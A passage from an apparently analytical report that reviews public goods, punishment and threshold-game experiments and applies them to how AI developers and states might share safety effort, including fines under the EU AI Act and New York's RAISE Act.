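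If players stop contributing because they have learned that keeping the money pays, they should remember this when the game restarts. But when Andreoni restarted his game in the 1988 experiments, people contributed again, which Fischbacher and Gächter regard as inconsistent with learning alone. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". The restart is equally hard to explain with Fischbacher and Gächter's rule about expectations, which depends only on the past and would not produce a sudden recovery. People must have treated the restart as a fresh chance. They may have hoped that others would be kinder, or seen another opportunity to profit from encouraging them.

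Games with computers are a harder test of the idea that people contribute out of kindness or fairness, because a computer cannot benefit from a contribution and has no intentions to reward. Ferraro and Vossler (2010) and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) still found that people who filled in contribution tables for a game with computers produced much the same mix of types as people who played with humans. About half looked like conditional cooperators, and in the 2016 experiment these were also the people most likely to misunderstand the game. Andreozzi and colleagues cite other experiments in which contributions rose and fell with random numbers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that a schedule of contributions that rises with those of others may reflect confusion.

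Andreozzi and colleagues report that cooperation stayed high throughout when experimenters grouped non-selfish players together. This is evidence against the view that contributions are mostly mistakes, because players should have corrected their mistakes whoever they were grouped with. A sceptic could answer that sorting people by how much they contribute also groups the most confused together. The result is also hard to reconcile with the average schedule, under which contributions decline even among conditional cooperators, unless the people in those groups matched others' contributions more closely than average.

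### What players learn from their earnings

In most experiments, players see both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned, so a fall in contributions could be a response to either. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two by varying what players saw. In the experiment, 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four. After each round, players saw only the others' contributions, only their own earnings, both, or nothing, depending on their group.

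Showing people their earnings made a difference even when they already knew the contributions. Anyone who understood the game could have worked out the earnings from the contributions.

| What players saw after each round | Groups | Decline per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

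Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of members' money in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent in groups that saw only contributions. The decline was 1.7 points a round faster in the groups that saw only earnings (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7). Showing groups earnings as well as contributions sped up the decline by a similar amount.

Before the nine rounds, every participant played one round with computers that chose at random. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had told them that their decision would not affect anyone else's earnings. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens. Players lost 0.6 tokens for each token they contributed, so the average participant lost about 5 tokens. In their first round with human partners, the same people contributed only a little more, just under half their tokens.

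When participants played with the computers again at the end, their average contributions had fallen to between 27 and 35 percent, and had fallen most among those who had seen their earnings. This is good evidence that at least some players learned how the game worked from their earnings. Without this result, one could argue that seeing the figures only made contributors feel their losses more keenly.

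Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data do not support their stronger claim that seeing others' contributions has a negligible effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. With only 21 groups in the comparison, this difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval also includes an effect of about 2 points, which is larger than the measured effect of seeing earnings. The experiment shows that learning contributes to the decline, but not how much people also respond to each other.

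Participants' own answers point towards confusion and self-interest. Only 25 percent correctly said no when asked whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider what the others contribute. When asked about their motive when playing with people, 54 percent said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 percent wanted the group to earn as much as possible even at their own expense. But they answered after nine rounds of mostly falling contributions, and may have given the motive they ended with.

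### Does better instruction remove the effect?

If confusion drives contributions, clear instructions should reduce them. Economists in Munich tested this with 93 students, telling some of them that they would earn the most by keeping everything, whatever the others did, and that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything. The students who read this explanation filled in similar tables to the others, and there was no detectable difference in contributions over ten rounds. But with so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 tokens or more in average contributions, and the measured difference was 1.7. The result makes it unlikely that confusion alone explains contributions, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

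Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and then compared how they played with humans and with computers. Participants contributed significantly more when their partners were human, and the mix of player types also differed. They still contributed when playing with computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to social norms that people carry over into the game.

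Two letters disputed the conclusion. Wang and colleagues had found that at most 4 percent of participants misunderstood the game, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that this figure depends on which question participants are asked. Wang and colleagues told participants that the others had contributed 30 units in total and asked which contribution would then earn the most. When they also asked an older question, whether the best contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute, 74 percent of participants in one of their two experiments answered incorrectly.

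The older question is harder, because a person who sees that giving nothing is best when the others have given 30 units may not realise that it is best at every other total too. Strømland and colleagues add that some players may wrongly believe their choice can influence the others within the same round. Wang and colleagues had found no link between wrong answers to the older question and how people played, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. In a sample of 2,042 people, about 40 percent gave a wrong answer to a question similar to the easier one, and those people had a different mix of types from the rest.

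In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that there was no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell how much the extra training achieved. They also see the contributions to computers as a sign of remaining confusion. In *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström found that the wording of the game affected how much people misread their incentives, and that this misreading was linked to how much they cooperated. A low rate of confusion under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another. In *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang, Li and colleagues maintained that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation in these experiments.

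It is hard to explain by a misunderstanding of payoffs why trained players cooperate more with humans than with computers, since the payoffs are the same in both cases. The close matchers in Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment did not look confused either. But these findings establish only that some matching is genuine. Generosity does not explain why people give 40 percent of their money to computers, and a count of rising schedules probably overstates how many players would reciprocate once they understood the game. No experiment has yet convincingly estimated how much of the decline comes from each cause.

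### What experienced and well-advised players would do

If partial matching is the main cause, good advice will not prevent the decline. A company could know exactly what a safety measure costs and want to do its part, yet still do somewhat less than its rival. Suppose one AI developer adds ten weeks of testing before a release, and each developer then takes turns adding four fifths as much as the other last added. The next three additions are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 weeks. Expelling free riders would not stop this decline, because neither developer is free riding.

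In the average schedule, a player gives 0.956 tokens even if the others give nothing. Raising that amount by one token raises the level at which contributions settle from 1.7 to 3.4, because players also respond to each other's extra contributions. Similarly, anything that makes some safety testing worthwhile for each company, whatever the others do, would raise the level of testing by more than its direct effect.

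If players contribute mainly because they are confused, a company with competent analysts should make only as much safety effort as serves its own interests from the start, so its effort would decline little. It would also have no reason to match a rival's effort, unless that effort changed what level was best for the company.

The results from Trento also suggest that players may reciprocate at first and stop as they gain experience. If developers behave the same way, a developer's response to a rival's first safety measure would be a poor guide to its response to the fifth. But if the Trento players stopped because the last round was near, developers would have less reason to stop, since they don't know when their interaction will end.

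Deliberation may also matter. In a large online experiment reported in *Second Thoughts on Free Riding*, Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström (2013) found that free riders took longer to decide than conditional cooperators, and that confusion or lower ability did not explain the difference. But selfish people may simply take longer over such choices, in which case giving a cooperative person more time would change nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that companies will free ride more because they put large decisions through several committees.

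Developers also probably do not understand their game better than students do. The Zurich students had to pass a test on the formula for their earnings. No developer has such a formula for safety effort, and its earnings are a poor guide to what that effort is worth. By the end of the quarter, a company that delays a release can see the sales it lost, but not any accident the delay prevented. If it learns from its earnings as the Lausanne players did, it may cut its safety effort even where that effort was worth the cost.

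## What punishment does to contributions

In the games described so far, a player who resented a free rider could respond only by contributing less. In other experiments, players can also pay to reduce each other's earnings, which economists call peer punishment. Contributions then usually stop falling, and in some groups nearly everyone ends up contributing everything. But both the punisher and the punished lose money, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer than it would have been without punishment.

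### The second stage

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) adds a second stage to the standard game. After the four players contribute, each sees what each of the other three contributed and can assign up to ten punishment points to any of them. Each point removes a tenth of the punished player's first-stage earnings. The punisher pays 1 token for one point, 4 tokens for three points and 30 tokens for ten.

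A player who cares only about money never pays to punish others in a one-shot game, because punishing earns nothing. If all players were like this, nobody would fear punishment, and contributions would be as low as they are without it. The same holds in a repeated game with a known last round, by the backward reasoning that applies to contributions.

The participants were 112 students, none of them in economics. Forty played in fixed groups and 72 in groups that changed every round, and everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The instructions referred to punishment only as "points". The screen listed the other players in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a particular person for a decision in an earlier round.

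| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 percent of the players contributed all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

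Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat had an effect before anyone had carried it out. Gradual learning from one's own earnings cannot explain these sudden changes. They do not require goodwill either, since a selfish player who expects to be punished for giving little has good reason to give more.

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of that player's earnings for the round. Players in these groups who were punished for giving less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

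Fehr and Gächter think people punish out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 francs when the rest of the group had given 14, 16 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 when the rest had given 3, 5 and 7.

Punishment also changes how much influence each type of player has. A few free riders can make cooperation collapse in a whole group when players cannot punish, but a model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt implies that even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full contributions if they are willing to punish.

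### When a fine makes contributing pay

At a marginal return of 0.4, a player gains 0.6 tokens by withholding one. Contributing therefore earns the player more only if they expect fines of more than 0.6 tokens for each token withheld.

Many later experiments use simpler prices, with each point costing the punisher 1 token and the punished player 3. A player who withholds 10 tokens gains 6, so two points cancel the gain, and three leave the player 3 tokens worse off than if they had contributed. If the player expects only an even chance of being punished, it takes more than four points to make withholding unprofitable on average.

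A rough calculation from Fehr and Gächter's figures suggests that fines made it unprofitable for their students to withhold tokens, though only barely in reshuffled groups. In fixed groups, each token a player gave below the others' average drew about 0.42 more punishment points. A point took a tenth of the player's earnings, or about 3 tokens, so each missing token cost about 1.3 tokens, twice the 0.6 it gained. In reshuffled groups, each missing token drew about 0.24 points and cost about 0.65 tokens. This may partly explain why contributions approached the maximum in fixed groups but stayed near 12 tokens in reshuffled ones.

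Players who gave more than the average received few punishment points, and the number did not vary significantly with how much more they gave. Punishment therefore gave low contributors a reason to give as much as the others, but gave nobody a reason to give more than that.

Players would also rather let someone else do the punishing. Suppose one player spends 3 tokens on three punishment points, and the free rider responds by contributing 10 more tokens in the next round. In a fixed group, the punisher gets 4 tokens back through the pot and comes out 1 ahead, while the two players who didn't punish gain 4 each. If groups are reshuffled between rounds, the punisher will probably be in a different group by then and get nothing back. Even so, players in reshuffled groups punished often enough to triple contributions.

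### Fines on the wrong people

These results do not hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in fixed groups and with the simpler price list.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
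| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students punished free riders about equally hard in most cities. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. In cities with more antisocial punishment, students contributed less when punishment was possible. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not raise contributions significantly.

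Contributing more saves people less in fines if they may be fined no matter how much they contribute. In the earlier example, a player who withheld 10 tokens gained 6 but lost 9 to three punishment points. If the same player would have received two points even for contributing in full, withholding adds only one point, which costs 3 tokens. That is less than the 6 tokens gained, so withholding is profitable again, even though the free rider is still punished more than the contributor.

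Revenge is one likely motive. In many of the cities, people who had been punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next, perhaps because they assumed those contributors had punished them. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. But 16 cities are too few to tell which of the many differences between countries was responsible.

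Weber and colleagues found little difference in antisocial punishment between students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Their game had only one round, so players could not take revenge. Differences between countries may therefore come partly from how people react to being punished, rather than from a general wish to harm contributors. The American and British students were also more likely to expect punishment for free riding, and expecting a fine deters people from free riding.

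In most of these experiments, players never learned who had punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, a working paper by Nikiforakis (2004), describes an experiment with a third stage, in which punished players saw who had fined them and could pay to fine those players back. In reshuffled groups, they did so after a quarter of the 136 punishments, and more than half of these return fines matched the original fine exactly.

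The paper reports that contributions in reshuffled groups averaged 3.6 tokens without any punishment and 3.8 with both punishment and counter-punishment. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since the three equally large sessions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8, which gives an overall average of 5.0. Counter-punishment therefore weakened the effect of punishment but may not have removed it. With counter-punishment, contributions in the last round averaged only 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a session without it.

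*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) concludes that cooperation broke down because cooperators who risked being fined in return were less willing to punish free riders. Groups earned less than they did in a game with no punishment.

### Whether the group ends up richer

Under the simpler price list, each punishment point costs the group 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the punished player. Each additional token in the pot raises the group's earnings by only 0.6, so a point must bring in almost 7 additional tokens over all the remaining rounds to make up for the loss. Punishment can easily do this if players rarely have to carry out the threat, but not if they fine each other constantly.

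In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less in the first round than groups without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups only from the ninth. By the last round, the advantage was about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in reshuffled groups. More rounds should therefore favour punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a 50-round experiment with fixed groups in which punishment raised both contributions and earnings.

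Most experiments vary one feature at a time, so it is hard to tell which features matter most. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. The marginal return on contributions ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Other features included whether players could chat, whether they knew when the game would end, whether they could see each other's earnings, whether they could reward as well as punish, and how much a fine cost the punisher and the punished player.

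The 7,100 participants, recruited online, played under 360 conditions. These came in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. The first wave covered 160 pairs and ran each condition once. The second wave, which followed a preregistered plan, covered 20 new pairs chosen at random and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' money in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. Contributions had far less room to rise than in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, which gave 38 percent without punishment.

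To compare earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. On average, punishment lowered the result from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could just about be due to chance. The averages hide large differences between settings:

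| Largest effects of punishment | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, best | 0.56 | 0.80 | +43% |
| First wave, worst | 0.78 | 0.44 | −44% |
| Second wave, best | 0.63 | 0.81 | +29% |
| Second wave, worst | 0.72 | 0.40 | −44% |

The often quoted range from +43 to −44 percent probably overstates how much the true effects vary. The 43 percent gain comes from the first wave, which ran each condition only once, so the researchers had to combine similar settings to estimate an effect. The best result in the more reliable second wave was a gain of 29 percent. Even in that wave, the best and worst of the 20 estimates are probably more extreme than the true effects, because each estimate is uncertain. The researchers estimate that only a little over a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences.

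The percentages also refer to the gains from cooperation, not to a player's total earnings. In the standard game, a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 would reduce average earnings from 28.6 tokens to 24.8, or 13 percent.

### What decides the outcome

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to build a statistical model that predicts how much a group will earn with punishment, given the features of the game and what a similar group earned without punishment. In the second wave, the model's predictions accounted for 53 percent of the variation in earnings. The average forecasts of 53 academics and of 500 laypeople were both hardly better than guessing the same figure every time, and none of the 553 people individually beat the model. The model's lead over the academics' average forecast narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, with only 20 new settings to predict.

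To find out which features mattered most, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises them |
| Money starts in the pot and players withdraw it | 18% | Raises them if players can withdraw any amount, lowers them if the choice is all or nothing |
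| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Raises them |

Two other features ranked high: whether players could contribute any amount or had to contribute all or nothing, and whether they could see each other's earnings. When earnings were visible, extra rounds helped less, even in groups that could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest players may lose the will to punish when they see free riders earning more, or may fear retaliation from those they fine.

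Communication mattered most for the predictions, but its 60 percent may overstate how much it improves the effect of punishment, because groups that can talk tend to cooperate more even without punishment. The model allowed for this by including the earnings of a group without punishment, but in the first wave those earnings came from a single group, so they are only a rough guide to how such groups usually do.

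The size of a fine relative to what the punisher pays to impose it made almost no difference to the model's predictions. This is surprising, because contributing pays only if the expected fine is large enough. Players may assign more punishment points when each point deducts less, which would keep the total fine about the same. Alsobay and colleagues also say that their model may have missed the effect.

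### Talking, choosing a group and appointing an authority

Communication can make up for some of the weaknesses of peer punishment. Players who talk can agree on how much everyone should give, which makes it clear what a fine is for, and they can avoid all fining the same person. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports that contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, whether or not punished players could punish in return. Each player kept the same label throughout that experiment, and counter-punishment did not lower cooperation, in contrast to Nikiforakis's result.

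People may also accept punishment more readily if they have chosen it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Most avoided sanctions at first, but over time everyone moved to the group that had them, where contributions were high. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The result held in five of them and was weaker, but in the same direction, in the other two.

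Group members did the punishing themselves in this experiment, so it is not evidence about an outside authority. The experiment also differs from AI safety in an important way, because participants who stayed in the group without sanctions got no share of the other group's pot. But if several developers prevent a catastrophe by forming a strict safety agreement, a developer that refused to join is just as safe as they are, without having had to follow the agreement's rules.

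An outside authority would remove some of the problems with peer punishment. Players could not take revenge by fining it, and they would not have to rely on one another to pay for punishment. The authority would not have to observe everyone. If it checked one player in four at random and charged a fine of more than 2.4 tokens for each token withheld, the expected fine would exceed the 0.6 tokens a player gains by withholding one. If everyone then contributed, there would be no fines, and the only cost would be checking.

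Antisocial punishment almost disappeared in experiments where a judge decided whom to punish, which suggests another advantage of giving a judge that power. Herrmann and colleagues see the harm done by antisocial punishment as one reason why modern states reserve punishment for themselves. They add that informal sanctions may work better where courts and police work well, so an authority need not replace punishment among players.

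### What developers can do to each other

A developer that sees a rival cut corners can always respond by reducing its own safety effort, but the standard game shows that this works poorly as punishment. Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each, the fourth contributes nothing, and one of the three wants to reduce the free rider's earnings by 3 tokens. Under the simpler price list, one punishment point does this for 1 token and affects nobody else. Without punishment points, the player has to withhold 7.5 tokens, since each token withheld costs every other player 0.4. The two players who contributed in full then lose 3 tokens each as well. The player who withholds gains 4.5 tokens, so the others cannot tell whether they are seeing a punishment or another free rider. If they are conditional cooperators, they will then contribute less.

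Similarly, a developer that drops its tests because a rival has dropped them raises the risk for careful companies and people outside the industry too. The threat of dropping tests could still deter a rival that fears a common disaster, but carrying it out would make that disaster more likely.

Developers could use more targeted penalties, such as refusing to work with a careless company on joint projects, withholding information from it or publicising its failures. But if they stopped warning it about newly found security flaws, its systems would become more dangerous, putting everyone at risk. Developers also compete with each other, and one that gains customers when a rival looks bad has reason to criticise careful rivals as well as careless ones, which would be a form of antisocial punishment. Competition law limits how far companies can agree to boycott another.

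Customers can punish a developer by switching to a competitor, but they mainly respond to failures that affect them. A customer has little reason to pay more for a model whose developer has done more to prevent a catastrophe, because each customer bears only a tiny part of that risk.

### Fines set by law

Governments are the closest equivalent to the outside authority. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

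The laboratory calculation shows how much the difference in the size of fines matters. Suppose a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could save 30 million by skipping a legally required evaluation, and sees a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined. The fine would have to exceed 300 million euros to make skipping unprofitable. The European maximum for this company, 600 million euros, would be enough. A fine of $1 million would be far too small even if the company were certain to be caught, although damage to its reputation or the threat of a court order might still deter it.

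A high maximum fine deters only companies that expect the authority to investigate them and impose a fine close to that maximum. The fines also apply to breaches of specific duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, not to making less effort than rivals. They can therefore bring the least careful companies up to the legal minimum, but they give no company a reason to exceed it. A higher minimum may still lead companies that match others' efforts to do more, as a higher guaranteed contribution does in the public goods game.

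### What states could impose on each other

No authority has power over states as the Commission has over companies, so penalties between states resemble peer punishment. A government could restrict exports of advanced chips to a country that neglects safety, put tariffs on its goods, bar its AI products from the domestic market or exclude it from joint research. Most of these measures also hurt the country that imposes them. A chip embargo, for example, costs that country's manufacturers sales, while every other country benefits from any safety effort the embargo brings about.

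Nikiforakis gives an example of how the threat of retaliation can discourage punishment. Governments were reluctant to punish countries that refused to sign the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. States usually know who has penalised them and can retaliate, as players could in the experiment with counter-punishment. The countries best able to penalise a major AI power are also likely to have the most trade to lose.

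Penalties between states must also depend on safety effort to encourage it. If one government restricts chip exports to another country for military reasons, and would do so however carefully that country tested its AI systems, the restriction gives that country no reason to test more. A student who expects to be fined whatever he or she contributes likewise has no reason to contribute more.

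## Games in which a shared loss is avoided only above a threshold

In a threshold game, a group avoids a shared loss only if its total contributions reach a target. Economists use these games to model dangers such as floods, where a four-metre sea wall may be little better than none if the water rises five metres. Players in these games also respond to what others give, but the threshold can make responding profitable even for someone who cares only about money.

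### Six players and a target of 120 euros

The best-known game of this kind comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six, and each received 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account, and everyone then saw what each player had paid. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. Nobody got their contributions back in either case.

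The target works out at 20 euros per player, half of what each had.

| Probability of loss | Groups that reached the target | Kept after giving 20 in a successful group | Expected after giving nothing in a failed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 20 | 36 |

At a 10 percent risk, players do better if nobody contributes, so it is unsurprising that every group missed the target. At 50 percent, players keep the same amount on average whether they share the cost or all give nothing. The group clearly gains by reaching the target only at 90 percent, and even then half of the groups failed. Groups that narrowly miss the target do worst. If the account ends at 118 euros in the 90 percent version, each player can expect to keep about 2 euros, half of what they could expect if nobody had paid.

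Suppose a selfish player still has all 40 euros and knows what the other five will give in total. The player can choose between closing the remaining gap and keeping the rest of the money, or giving nothing and keeping an expected 4 euros at a 90 percent risk of loss, 20 at 50 percent, or 36 at 10 percent. The player should therefore close a gap of up to 36 euros at a 90 percent risk, 20 at 50 percent, and 4 at 10 percent.

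| Total from the other five | Best contribution at 90% risk | At 50% risk | At 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 118 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 90 percent risk, this player gives nothing until the others' total reaches about 84 euros, then gives 36 euros, and after that gives one euro less for every extra euro from the others. Unlike in a one-shot standard game, the player may be giving more just to protect their savings, so someone who saw only the jump from nothing to 36 euros might mistake them for a conditional cooperator.

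Money already paid is gone whether or not the group succeeds, so it doesn't affect how much more a player is willing to pay. A player who has given 16 euros and has 24 left would pay up to 21.60 more at a 90 percent risk. Once the account reaches 120, another euro achieves nothing, so both selfish and generous players have reason to stop.

Many ways of dividing the cost are stable, in the sense that nobody gains by changing course alone. At a 90 percent risk, three players could give 30 euros each and the other three 10. The players who gave 30 would resent it, but they would keep 10 euros instead of the 4 they could expect by giving nothing. An outcome where nobody gives anything is also stable, since no single player can raise 120 euros. Part of the difficulty is therefore coordination, because the players have to settle on the same plan.

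Players also have to decide when to contribute. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated a population in which strategies that earned more became more common. When the risk was high, the winning strategy gave nothing in the first half of the game and a full fair share in the second. It outcompeted strategies that contributed steadily from the start.

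Players do not always wait until the last rounds to contribute enough. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the game at a public fair in Barcelona, with a 90 percent risk of loss and a promise to spend the collected money on planting trees. Every group reached the target. Players gave more than the 12 euros per round needed early on and stopped once the target was safe. In Milinski's experiment, by contrast, contributions fell behind the pace needed, and the groups that succeeded caught up in the last rounds.

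### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Milinski's players knew the threshold was 120 euros. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players know only a range. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at 1 euro each to put in a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pot held fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost 15 euros.

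In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed, and every number in the range was equally likely. Suppose the range runs from 140 to 160. Once the pot holds 140 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one in 20, which is worth 75 cents to a player who stands to lose 15 euros. More generally:

return to the contributor from one more chip = 0.05 + 15 / width of the range

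An expensive chip costs 1 euro, so it pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. A selfish player will contribute below that width if the others do, but gains by holding back above it.

| Threshold | Contributor's return from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Depends on whether it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
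| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the versions with the three wider ranges, the loss was almost inevitable. Cooperation was still worthwhile for the group in every version. If every player had contributed all 20 chips in the version with the widest range, each would have finished with 30 euros, including a reserve of 20 euros that they could not spend on chips. If nobody had contributed, each would have finished with 16 euros.

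By the same formula, when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each euro spent on an expensive chip within that range returned 20 cents to the contributor and 2 euros to the group, as in an ordinary public goods game with a marginal return of 0.2. A very uncertain threshold therefore gives a selfish player no more reason to cooperate than a benefit that grows steadily with each contribution.

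Whether contributing pays depends on how wide the range is compared with the size of the loss. If each player had stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, contributing would have paid even with the widest range. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries have enough to gain by avoiding a threshold, a treaty to do so needs no other enforcement, because the catastrophe itself is the penalty. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to harm cooperation less than uncertainty about the threshold. In an earlier experiment, from 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the loss left cooperation intact.

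In the experiment reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group reached the threshold when players knew exactly what it was. Uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the cost fairly.

### When nobody knows the deadline

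A group that knows the threshold may still not know how many rounds it has to reach it. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated Milinski's game in Brussels with a 90 percent risk and no mention of climate. Some groups played exactly ten rounds. For others, a virtual die could end the game after any round, starting from the eighth in one version and the sixth in another. All three versions averaged ten rounds, and the players knew this.

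Players who did not know the deadline paid earlier and divided the cost less equally, with more of them giving well above or below 20 units. About two thirds of the groups succeeded when the deadline was certain. The rate was similar when the game could end from the eighth round on, and lower when it could end from the sixth. These rates are rough because each version had only 12 to 15 groups.

Unusually, the deadline in this experiment seemed to affect whether players matched each other's contributions at all. With a known deadline, a player's contribution did not depend significantly on what the others had given in the previous round. With an unknown one, players in successful groups gave more after the others had given more, while players in failed groups did so less or not at all. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think reciprocity helped those successful groups. But some of the correlation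 may come from timing. If everyone plans to give more early on and less later, each player's contributions will rise and fall with the others' even if nobody is responding to anyone else. Groups that happen to contain generous people will also give more and succeed more often.

AI developers do not know when any particular safety problem will become urgent. If they behaved like the players in Brussels, the uncertainty would encourage early effort, but a few developers would do most of it.

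### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

Milinski's players all had the same amount of money. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues created inequality in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011) by having a computer make the first three rounds of contributions. In equal groups, it took 2 euros per round from every player. In unequal groups, it took 4 euros per round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor players with 28 euros and the rich ones with 40. Each group's account then held 36 euros and needed 84 more, an average of 14 from each player.

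The risk of loss was 50 percent. A poor player who paid 14 euros would keep 14, the same amount he or she could expect to keep by paying nothing. A rich player who paid 14 would keep 26, compared with an expected 20 from paying nothing. Equal payments from then on would therefore benefit the rich but not the poor, who would gain only if the rich paid more than half of the amount still needed.

In half the groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to give, but these announcements were not binding.

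| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

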